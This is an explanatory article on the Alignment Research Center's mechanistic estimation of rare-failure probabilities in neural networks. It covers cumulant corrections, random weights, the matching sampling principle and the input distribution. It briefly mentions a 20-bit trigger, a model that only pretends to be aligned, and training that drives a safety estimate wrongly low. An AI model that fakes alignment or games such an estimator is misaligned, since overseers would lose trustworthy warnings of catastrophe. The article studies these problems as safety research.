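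### Why does truncation work here but not on the trigger?

The probability of a rare failure can sometimes be estimated without seeing one, partly because it is a single average, which can be right even when the individual predictions are wrong. The degree-3 part of the trigger's indicator is wrong about which inputs are unsafe, but its constant coefficient is exactly 2^(−20), the true probability, because truncation doesn't change the constant. That number is hard to find from samples, but an algorithm that reads the weights can sometimes calculate it.

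The two methods also truncate different things. The low-degree part of the trigger replaces the verdict with a smooth polynomial, while Wu and colleagues keep the sharp threshold and approximate the distribution of the number that goes into it. Suppose the threshold is 3 and that number has mean 0, variance 1 and a third cumulant of 0.1. A Gaussian exceeds 3 with probability 0.135%. The first correction adds one sixth of the third cumulant times the threshold's third Hermite coefficient (0.035), which raises the estimate to 0.194%. In the experiments, leaving out such corrections caused most of the error in a purely Gaussian estimate.

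Further out in the tail, the corrections become too large to trust. At a threshold that a Gaussian exceeds one time in a million, the same third cumulant would add 1.8 times the original estimate.

The 20-bit trigger has this problem as well. The number of conditions that hold has mean 10 and variance 5. A Gaussian with these values exceeds 19.5 about 11 times in a million, but the true probability that all 20 conditions hold is just under one in a million. The third cumulant is zero, so it doesn't change the estimate, and including the fourth gives about −2 in a million, which can't be a probability. An evaluator would learn from the Gaussian estimate that the trigger is possible and rare, but not how rare.

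### What random weights contribute

A neuron in a wide random network adds up many small contributions, so by the central limit theorem its input is nearly Gaussian. Random signs in the weights bring it even closer. If the n contributions were independent and had weights of size 1/√n, each would add a term of size n^(−3/2) to the third cumulant, which is zero for a Gaussian. These terms could add up to about 1/√n (1/16 for 256 neurons) if the weights all had the same sign, but with random signs they mostly cancel, leaving about 1/n (1/256).

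Training can create dependence that low-order cumulants do not capture. Suppose one neuron learns to output the product of two others, all with values +1 and −1. Each pair of the three is uncorrelated, so an algorithm that tracks only means and covariances would estimate a one in eight chance that all three are −1. This never happens, because when the first two are both −1, their product is +1. A third-order cumulant would reveal the dependence, but if a neuron output the product of four others, detecting it would require a fifth-order cumulant. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about eight trillion groups of five, and the algorithm would need to identify which ones matter.

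The Center suggests supplying this information as "advice" that the training process updates after every step. The advice might describe the structured part of the weights, with the rest treated as random. The Center compares its results for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects extending them to trained networks to be much harder.

### The matching sampling principle

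The estimator belongs to a larger program based on the matching sampling principle. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives an average-case form of the principle, which says that for any architecture and level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling on random networks of that architecture. A mechanistic estimator works from the network's structure instead of observing its outputs. For trained networks, Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic method that is also given the training history can match any estimation procedure.

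Wu and colleagues call this conjecture bold. They note that, if true, it would allow someone to estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the two programs' strategies, without playing any games. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation* separates three settings: random problems, worst-case problems with advice, and trained networks whose advice is learned during training on the same computing budget. The results so far are mostly for random problems. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* adds results for random logical formulas, random intersections of halfspaces, and other random problems. Even for random MLPs, matching sampling remains an open problem when the network is very deep, or when its width is fixed and the required error keeps shrinking.

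### Is it feasible, and would it make models safer?

Skeptics can argue that accurate estimation is infeasible for trained networks. An estimator with a small relative error on every network could determine whether any logical formula has a solution, so it would face the same obstacle as an exact verifier. The Center replies that it doesn't need an estimator that works on every network without help. Training develops a network's structure step by step, so the training process might also be able to record that structure as advice for the estimator.

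Nobody has yet shown that this works, and the Center's executive director calls its agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one by minimizing the mechanistic estimate of its error. This worked slightly less well than ordinary training, possibly because the estimator's guarantees no longer hold once training changes the weights. The Center also concedes that its proposal to treat advice as a compressed description of the weights doesn't quite work as stated.

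The safety benefit is also uncertain. If estimates are judged by mean squared error, an estimator that always returns zero can match sampling on a sufficiently rare failure, so the principle alone doesn't guarantee a useful warning. The Center hopes that understanding a network's structure will give much more than the principle requires. Its example, as 4o4-ai summarizes it, is a catastrophe that needs three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million. Observing it by sampling would take about 10^18 trials. If the conditions were known to be independent, an estimator could measure the probability of each one with about three million samples and multiply the results.

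Another concern is that the explanation behind such an estimate could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* accepts this because the explanation is meant for an algorithm. The Center plans to train the model until its estimated probability of catastrophe is acceptably low. This could prevent failures that never occurred in training, including those of a model that only pretends to be aligned. But training might also find weights that make the estimate wrongly low, so the plan requires an estimator that stays accurate when models are trained against it.

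### The input distribution and the detector

Any such estimate applies only to the chosen input distribution. The methods described here used independent tokens, fixed prompts or Gaussian numbers, and Wu and colleagues list real-world data, which is available only as samples, as an unsolved case. The Center proposes covering unforeseen inputs with a distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive in use. The rate of harm in use is then at most M times the estimated rate, where M is the largest density ratio in the earlier bound. But a very wide distribution makes M enormous. If M is one billion, claiming at most one failure per million uses would require a reliable estimate of 10^(−15), far below anything in these experiments.

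The estimate also needs a detector of harm. The Center suggests that another language model could do this, for example by judging whether a piece of code contains bugs. Missed harm is as much a problem here as in a formal proof, and false alarms matter just as much when harm is very rare. If one output in a million is harmful and the detector wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, the estimated rate will be about 100 times too high. Importance sampling with such a detector would mostly find harmless outputs that it wrongly flags.
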